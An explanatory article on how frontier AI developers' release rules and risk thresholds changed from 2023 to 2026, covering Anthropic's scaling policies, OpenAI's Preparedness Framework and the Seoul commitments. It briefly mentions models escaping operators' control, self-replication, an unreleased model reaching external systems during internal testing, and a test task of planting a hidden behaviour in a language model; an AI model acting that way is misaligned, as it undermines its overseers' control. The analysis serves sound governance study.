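# How the operational meaning of "safe enough to deploy" has changed for frontier AI models

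## What a rule for releasing a model has to specify

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability level of its time. The few companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. They worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks, or escape its operators' control. Anthropic published the first company rule for making this decision in September 2023. Other developers followed, and the European Union and several American states have since written rules too. Developers keep revising their rules, and the practical meaning of "safe enough" has changed in the process.

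A rule that only requires a model to be "safe" is incomplete, because no release is free of risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has named one. Their example is a 0.01% rise in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is safe, if one accepts more risk than the other. A company that has paid to train a model also has good reason to decide afterwards that the risk it measured was acceptable. A limit written down beforehand makes this harder, though Koessler and colleagues concede that it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

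Older industries set the limit as a number. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. AI developers have no long accident record, and their risk estimates are still unreliable, so they mostly use proxies for risk.

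### The seven parts

A rule has to specify seven things to settle whether a model can be released: the harm feared, the capability threshold, the test, the safeguards, the acceptance criterion, the decision-maker, and any exception for rivals' actions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers all seven and provides real wording for each. The numbers below are for a hypothetical developer that has just trained a model, M.

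A release rule has to specify the **harm** it covers, which also determines what it leaves out. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It handles political persuasion elsewhere because, it says, the risks do not fit this definition. M's developer fears a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

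A **capability threshold** is a specified level of dangerous ability that triggers duties for the developer once a model reaches it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. M's developer sets its threshold at a model that at least doubles the rate at which novices produce a workable plan for growing a known pathogen. Capability is only a proxy for risk. As Koessler and colleagues note, the danger also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared, and a capability threshold accounts for neither.

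A release rule has to specify how the model will be tested. OpenAI runs automated evaluations with cutoff scores set in advance, and can add deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks by hired experts. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. In a hypothetical example, the developer of model M measures uplift, meaning how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it. Of 100 novices with only the internet, 10 produce a workable plan, compared with 25 of another 100 who also have M. The success rate is 2.5 times as high with M, so M has crossed the rule's threshold.

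**Safeguards** are measures that lower the chance of harm. Against malicious users, OpenAI lists refusals that withstand attack, monitoring that catches misuse in time, and access limited to people it has reason to trust. It also requires protection against model theft. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends fixing in advance which safeguards apply at each level of expected harm. M's developer requires a classifier, a separate, smaller model that blocks dangerous requests. It must stop 95% of these requests in testing, and it stops 96%.

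The rule needs an **acceptance criterion** that states how much risk is tolerable once the safeguards are in place. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but gives no figure. M's developer allows a release to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the attack. Its analysts estimate that M without safeguards would add 20 in 10,000. If the risk falls in proportion to the requests blocked (an optimistic assumption, since real attackers rephrase and try again), the classifier reduces this to 0.8 in 10,000, and M meets the criterion.

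The rule has to name **the decision-maker**. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable accident rate, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits for AI too. At M's developer, a safety committee advises and the chief executive decides. The committee is uneasy that the 96% rests on only two weeks of attack testing and advises waiting a month, but the chief executive overrules it.

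OpenAI's policy lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It may do so only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, if it announces the change, and if it stays more protective than the other developer. M's developer has no such clause, although a rival already sells a similar model whose classifier stops only half of dangerous requests.

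The decision is to release the model with the classifier switched on. In the table, one part of the rule changes at a time and M stays the same.

| Part changed | New rule | Verdict on M |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack that kills 50 people or more | No release. Smaller attacks are likelier: 100 in 10,000 without safeguards, 4 in 10,000 with them |
| Capability threshold | The model triples novices' success | Release with no classifier, since 2.5 falls short of 3 |
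| Test | Novices use the ordinary M, which often refuses | Release with no classifier. Only 12 of 100 succeed, a ratio of 1.2 |
| Safeguards | The classifier must stop 99% | No release until the classifier improves |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 0.5 in 10,000, to leave a safety margin | No release, since 0.8 is too high |
| Decision-maker | The safety committee has the last word | A month's delay |
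| Exception for rivals | The classifier need only beat the rival's, and the risk limit is waived | Release with a cheaper classifier that stops 80%, leaving 4 in 10,000 |

The changes to the threshold and the test do the most damage, though they look like technicalities. Either change allows M to be released with an added risk of 20 in 10,000, 25 times what the original rule allowed. Nobody checks M against the acceptance criterion, because M never triggers the duties that lead to it.

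One defence is to waive the safeguards only after finding that the model is clearly below the threshold. The weaker test would not show this. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 1.2 runs from about 0.5 to 2.6, so a doubling remains quite possible. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet Californian and European law, that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. Safety margins serve the same purpose, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave them out.

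### Internal deployment, limited release and general release

M went on general release, so the public or any paying customer could use it. A developer can also choose a limited release, to selected and vetted users, or internal deployment, within the company that built the model. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period and concludes that a model's risk depends on the conditions of its deployment. If the developer gave M only to fifty vetted vaccine laboratories, far fewer would-be attackers could use it than under general release, and a classifier that stops 80% of dangerous requests might be enough.

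Keeping a model inside the company avoids the risks from outside users but creates another, because staff may give the model access to code, computers and networks that no customer would get. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. A rule that applies only at release would not have covered that model.

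Whether existing rules cover a company's internal use of a model depends partly on how they define "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the term could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before a model at its High threshold is deployed externally. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the higher Critical threshold, it requires safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. Outsiders can check little of this. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external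 oversight.

### Absolute, residual and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place, which is 0.8 in 10,000 for M. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what already exists, so it depends on the baseline.

With the cheaper classifier, M adds 4 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI models, which is four times the developer's limit. But the rival's model is already on sale with weaker protection, and if every would-be attacker would use that one anyway, M adds almost nothing. The two results differ only because the baseline changes, since the model, the classifier and the attackers are the same in both calculations.

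Developers do not agree on the baseline. OpenAI sets its biological threshold relative to the tools available in 2021. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), Meta counts a model as critical only if the feared scenario would not occur without that particular model. Other possible baselines are human performance and the company's own previous model.

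There is a reasonable case for judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, and strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts this reasoning for models that anyone can download, but adds that a comparison on the day of release does not rule out later harm, since users can train the protections away. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

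If each model is compared with the one before it, total risk can keep growing even though every release passes M's limit. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk left by the last. All ten pass, but the total risk has risen by 10 in 10,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and asks developers to state which kind of baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects judging each downloadable model against the developer's last one.

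Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen developers with published frameworks referred to competitors' models in this way. They doubt that the reasoning is sound even for a single release. It assumes that attackers know about the weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. It also assumes that a company can assess a rival's safeguards, when companies struggle to assess their own. And some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. These objections seem strong against a clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards, but they have much less force against a fixed baseline such as the tools of 2021.

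### Three explanations for why the rules changed

The rules may have converged on the same definition across companies and governments, moved toward whatever developers could already achieve, or changed with the evidence about what models can do. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing the wording before and after each change, the test results at the time, and the safeguards the developer already had.

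Rules converge when those written by different authors grow more alike over time. The parts of the rule need to be compared separately, because two companies can use rules with the same structure and still reach opposite verdicts on M. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve company policies and found that all twelve described safeguards for deployment, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that such frameworks differ in their thresholds, in how often developers test, and in the buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold.

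The clearest sign of drift is a developer loosening a threshold shortly before one of its models would have crossed it. Another is a revision that keeps every safeguard already running but drops the ones that would have been hard to build. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes something close to this in Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which lowered no existing protection but gave up the commitment to pause and turned a demanding security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also reports Anthropic's argument that the old thresholds triggered such burdensome duties that the company had an incentive not to declare them crossed. Drift of that kind would be harder to detect because it would affect only the company's findings on whether a threshold had been crossed, not the text of the policy.

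If a rule tracks evidence, it changes after a new test result and in the direction the result supports. For example, a developer might tighten a threshold after a trial shows more uplift than expected. Loosening can also track evidence, if a good study finds that the feared ability makes little difference in practice, so the direction of a change doesn't by itself show whether the rule tracks evidence. Over several revisions, a developer that follows the evidence would be expected to both tighten and loosen its rule. Tightening is only weak evidence that a developer does this if it already had the newly required safeguard in place, because the change then required nothing new.

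The timing of a change can also be ambiguous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a coming model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and eWeek reported that the company was rewriting its framework. The rewrite followed new evidence, as we would expect if the framework were tracking evidence. But it also came just as the April 2025 version was about to apply, and that version called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for the Critical level.

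The three explanations can all be true at once. Developers might revise their rules after seeing real test results, settle on safeguards they already know how to build, and end up resembling one another because they all did both.

Stricter wording does not necessarily mean stricter practice. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets the figure at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is far more demanding on paper. But its second tier for biological weapons repeats the Preparedness Framework's older High threshold almost word for word, including the comparison with the tools of 2021. A model that stays below one therefore stays below the other, despite the different harm figures.

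## The first written rules and the Seoul commitments, 2023 to 2024

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary pledges to the White House. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, they promised to make sure their products were safe before introducing them. Eight more companies signed in September. The companies committed to testing, but the pledges did not specify any test result that should stop a release.

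### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The idea came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a model-testing organisation later renamed METR. The policy covered catastrophes that a model could directly cause and that would not happen without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

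Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level specified a set of capabilities and the safeguards required for a model that had them.

| Level | What the model can do | Protection against theft | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to a catastrophe, like a chess program | None | None |
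| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful in practice | Enough to stop opportunistic attackers | Usage rules, refusal training, classifiers, a published description of the model |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | World-class experts try to extract seriously dangerous help and fail; automated detection of misuse |
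| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. Anthropic had tested a similar model for biological risks and worked with ARC on tests of autonomy, and both sets of results were strictly below ASL-3. The company already had most of the ASL-2 safeguards in place, which overlapped heavily with the White House pledges, and it said the policy did not change current uses of Claude. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

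The policy tied training and release to different safeguards. Anthropic had to have the ASL-3 protections against theft in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and had to meet the ASL-3 conditions for use before anyone, including its own staff, could use one. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training or delay the release. The policy presents this as something the levels imply, but *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, calls the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

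Serious tests are too slow to run continuously, so Anthropic planned to run them after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have needed without any improvement in technique, so it counts better methods as well as more computing power. The tests were meant to trigger while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that a pause would come in time.

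Suppose a model would reach ASL-3 at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and Anthropic doesn't have to test again until 396. The test then triggers while the model is still about a third short of 600, which leaves room for training to continue while the testers finish. If the buffer had been smaller than the interval between tests, a model could have passed one test and crossed the threshold before the next.

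When a test triggered, Anthropic would check whether its ASL-3 protections against theft were ready. If so, it would switch them on and continue training. If not, it had to stop and investigate. If the test proved too cautious, the company could write a new one, but it had to update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. If the model was in fact close to ASL-3, training would stay on hold until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

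Anthropic published a test for autonomy with a numerical threshold, though it called the tasks placeholders. Each of the five tasks, such as adding a hidden behaviour to an open-source language model, was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. The model had ten tries at each task and passed if it succeeded once. A model that passed half of the tasks would reach ASL-3. Anthropic had no such test for biological weapons, where it had chosen to start its work on misuse. A model would reach ASL-3 in that area if it "substantially" increased the risk compared with search engines and textbooks, and the company was still working out with outside experts how to measure that.

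Anthropic also left other companies' language models out of the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make one of its own acceptable. It reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow

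Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) introduced a scorecard for four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI would grade each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, both with and without safeguards. The grade with safeguards determined what the company could do next.

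| Grade | CBRN weapons | Cybersecurity | What OpenAI could do with a model at this grade after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | Helps attackers only with work such as translation | Release it |
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Makes attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks | Release it |
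| High | Helps anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a known threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one | Finds and exploits valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Helps anyone at all create a known threat, or enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one | Finds and exploits flaws of every severity in all software | Neither, apart from work that makes it safer |

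OpenAI's rule specified how far a model's risk had to be reduced but not how to reduce it, while Anthropic's listed many of the measures it would need. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that scored high without safeguards could still go on general release if refusals and monitoring brought it down to medium. OpenAI also counted restricting a model to trusted users as a possible safeguard. This flexibility made the second round of tests, with safeguards in place, especially important. If OpenAI's testers failed to get past the refusals but real attackers later succeeded, the medium rating would have been wrong from the start.

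The beta was stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, since it called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. But it did not state the size of any buffer or give pass marks. The scorecard's sample tests used the letters X and Y in place of percentages, and OpenAI described its own thresholds as speculative. Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) quoted Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, as saying "We really need to have science," which the framework lacked at the time.

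OpenAI's leadership could decide without hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could overrule the leadership. Qualified outsiders were to audit the scores. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was glad the document existed but found it vague in several places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. He thought the framework would work only if OpenAI followed its spirit and did not game the metrics.

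Under this rule, a medium grade had no effect on release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that OpenAI graded its o1-preview and o1-mini models medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. The limit on release lasted until 2025. In a progress report published that February, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that only models graded medium or below could be released. It replaced the framework two months later.

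Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and organised them around Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements* quotes a later version of the framework, which defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. To set a level, the company traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need.

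METR first compared the three companies' policies in August 2024. All three companies had set capability thresholds, promised stronger protection against theft and misuse as models approached those thresholds, and given conditions for halting development and release. These similarities are weak evidence that the companies had independently reached the same view of safety, because Anthropic wrote its policy on METR's advice and OpenAI cited METR's work on responsible scaling as an example for the industry.

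### What the companies promised in Seoul

Governments then asked other developers to write similar rules. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK government, 2024). Three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, already had frameworks. The other thirteen were Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI from the United States; Cohere from Canada; Mistral AI from France; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi; and Zhipu.ai from China.

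Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced. It also promised to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models were to the thresholds. It would develop and release a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", if no safeguards could achieve that, it would not develop or release the model. It would publish a framework explaining all this by the next summit, in France.

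The wording on residual risk was an advance on the White House pledges because it connected a test result to a decision. But each signatory chose its own thresholds, which it could define by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. The text required only that it be possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. Home governments could give input "as appropriate", and there was no penalty for a company that missed the deadline or set its thresholds too high for its models to reach. A company could also change its approach if it published its reasons. The UK government announced at the end of the summit that 27 nations would work on shared risk thresholds, which might have provided a common standard, but the companies' frameworks were due within nine months.

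Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. It also found distinctive similarities between the Seoul text and a separate set of Chinese industry commitments, including promises to have testers attack the models to find severe threats. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

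By that deadline, only six of the original sixteen companies had fully met their commitments, while four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The tracker came from the Midas Project, a watchdog group, whose press release appeared in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company could therefore meet each commitment on paper with a threshold that outsiders found too vague to use.

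METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index that METR compiled after the summit, shows who eventually published:

| Record of publishing | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) | None |
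| Had not published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

xAI had only a draft ready in February 2025. It set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed that too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*.

The published frameworks also differed widely. Some closely resembled the early ones. Microsoft graded models low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did, and Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" echoed Google DeepMind's. Cohere's framework dealt mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and unlawful discrimination. *Common Elements* finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, and no conditions for halting a release in those of Cohere, Magic and Nvidia. The Seoul text allowed other kinds of threshold, so omitting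 capability thresholds was not necessarily a breach. It is harder to reconcile the missing halting conditions with a promise not to release a model whose risks were intolerable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that earlier pause commitments had since been weakened or dropped at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

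### Anthropic rewrites its rule

Anthropic replaced its policy on 15 October 2024, after working under it for a year. It also published a list of where it had not kept to the letter of version 1.0. The list has four entries and is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to the policy.

The company had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the placeholder tasks for autonomy without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage in the policy could be read as requiring an update. Some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's full ability. In one domain, it had relied on observation and rough predictions for the sixfold buffer instead of designing the tests to establish it, because no available technique could give a confident figure.

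Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe of the three-day lapse, but the missing elicitation techniques matter more because they affect whether a test result is meaningful. One of them, best-of-N, lets the model try several times and keeps the best answer. A model that solves a task on one try in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Without the technique, testers can easily conclude that a model lacks an ability that an attacker would find by trying repeatedly. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model's abilities, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

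Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, changed most of the provisions the company had struggled with. The table compares the wording.

| Part of the rule | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| When to test | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Every fourfold rise, or after six months of improvements made since training |
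| Safety buffer | Sixfold | No figure; informal forecasts of how the model might improve |
| How to pass | The model stays below the mark on tests set in advance | Anthropic makes a case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
| Autonomous work on tasks of two to eight hours | Triggers ASL-3 | Triggers more tests and faster preparation |
| Biological and other CBRN weapons | "Substantially" more risk than search engines and textbooks | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, compared with what was online in 2023 |
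| AI research | Mentioned only as a guess about ASL-4 | A threshold of its own |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures that give equal assurance; if none will do, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
| Exception for rivals | Only in an extreme emergency | If a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this poses a serious risk for the world |

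The new policy can be defended as the repair of a rule that did not work. Anthropic had picked the three-month interval before it had any experience running the tests, and it found that the pace made its teams rush through frequent evaluations instead of improving them. Nobody knew how to measure a sixfold buffer, so keeping the number would have meant claiming a precision the company did not have. Anthropic had also warned in version 1.0 that the autonomy tasks would almost certainly change.

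Some of the changes made the rule stricter. Under version 1.0, a model passed if it stayed below the threshold. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it even with foreseeable improvements, so a badly designed test could no longer clear a model by default. The company also promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The new weapons threshold was easier to test because it specified the kind of person involved, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree, with up to a year and enough money. This also brought the threshold much closer to OpenAI's "high" grade from ten months earlier.

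A more suspicious reader would notice how often Anthropic resolved a lapse by changing the requirement. It missed a deadline by three days and gave itself three more months, although one would have been more than enough. When it could not demonstrate the buffer, it removed the figure. But the buffer had made the promise to pause credible, because it gave people reason to expect a warning before a model became dangerous.

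Anthropic's own figures suggest that the old buffer would have been too small for the longer testing interval. A footnote to version 2.0 gives an informal estimate that improvements made after training increase effective compute threefold each year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A model just short of the fourfold trigger could therefore have reached 5.3 times its effective compute at the last test under the old interval, and 6.9 times under the new one. A sixfold buffer covers only the first figure. The calculation is rough, and real progress comes in jumps, but it shows that the three-month interval and sixfold buffer in version 1.0 depended on each other.

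The new method of passing also gave the company more discretion. Under version 1.0 the tests were part of the policy, so changing them required the board's approval. Anthropic says in its changelog that its best tests changed too often for that to be practical. Under version 2.0 the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the case for a model is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy, see the decision before release but have no vote on it under the policy.

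The charitable account of the changes to the interval and the buffer seems mostly right. Anthropic made them after a year of real testing, and it voluntarily published its lapses. But it had learned about its own ability to run tests, and none of the four lapses revealed anything new about how dangerous the models were.

By contrast, Anthropic reversed its position on the autonomy threshold. It had said that a model able to do those tasks needed ASL-3 protection, and a year later it said that such a model did not. In the changelog, the company explained that the original threshold was a stopgap while it developed a better sense of the threats, and that it now believed ASL-3 was unnecessary at that level. It cited no experiment. The belief may well have been correct, but the change also removed a trigger for the ASL-3 safeguards while they were unfinished. Many of the planned security measures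 were in place in October 2024, but the company was still building the classifiers and monitoring for public use of its models.

The wider exception for rivals had even less to do with the lapses. In 2023 Anthropic had refused to use other companies' models to justify its own. In 2024 it wrote in a footnote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund observe that the clause made all the policy's commitments conditional in principle, although many people still believed that the promise to pause was binding. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026.

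## The 2025 revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025. According to OpenAI, tests had shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but it expected that to change soon. Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025, and again in April 2026. Both companies kept the basic design, in which dangerous abilities trigger safeguards, but rewrote the thresholds and the standard the safeguards have to meet.

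### What OpenAI tracks

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework gives five criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, meaning that one can trace a path from a model's abilities to the harm. It must be measurable by tests that closely follow the danger, and severe by OpenAI's definition. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it.

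Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met the criteria, but persuasion, one of the four original categories, did not. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. It now relies on rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a second list, called "research categories", for a different reason. Much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk by itself. The second list also includes a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided. OpenAI studies the risks on this list but has set no High or Critical thresholds for them. The measurability criterion can therefore exclude a risk because testers know too little about it,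 even if the risk is large. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse to help build nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI also dropped the low and medium grades, which it said had no operational role in its work. A model now reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
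|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to the right equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Creates working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from one high-level instruction |
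| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Compared with the 2023 wording, some of these thresholds are looser and others stricter. In biology, a model that could help anyone create a known threat used to count as Critical, but would now reach only High. A model that helped an expert develop a new threat used to count as High, but Version 2 mentions new threats only at Critical, and only if they are highly dangerous. In cybersecurity, OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. A model once had to find and exploit flaws in all software, but now it only has to do so in "many" well-defended critical systems.

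### How OpenAI judges safeguards

In 2023, OpenAI based release decisions on rerunning its capability tests with the safeguards on. It called this a "flawed approach" in the change log to version 2. A model that refuses every test question gets a reassuring score, even if anyone can get an answer by rewording the questions.

Version 2 assesses the model's abilities and its safeguards separately. A Capabilities Report, which replaced the old scorecard, collects the results of the capability tests. The Safety Advisory Group uses it to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing first. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm and match each with safeguards. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The report estimates the remaining risk and states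 any notable limitations.

The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest an alternative, such as a different kind of deployment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the group's job as advising leadership on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". Leadership makes the final decision and appoints the group's members to one-year terms.

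The requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm is the vaguest part of the rule. Each safeguard can have a numerical pass mark, but nobody has to say how much risk would be tolerable if they all passed. OpenAI says its examples of safeguards are not a definitive checklist and that many of the techniques need further research. That is a good reason to leave the list open, but it doesn't explain why the company could not name even a rough limit on risk.

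Version 2 also changed when OpenAI tests its models, no longer tying new tests to a doubling of effective compute. OpenAI tests every frontier model before external release, as well as internal agents that substantially advance what its systems can do. It retests an existing model if the conditions of its use change enough to make earlier reports out of date. The company argued that advances in reasoning let it improve models without as much extra training, so it releases them more often and needs automated tests that can keep up. Improving models with less extra training also makes compute a poorer guide to when a model has become more dangerous. But more of the testing may now happen when a finished model is awaiting release, unless OpenAI's forecasts of severe risk prompt it to test earlier.

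### One model under both rules

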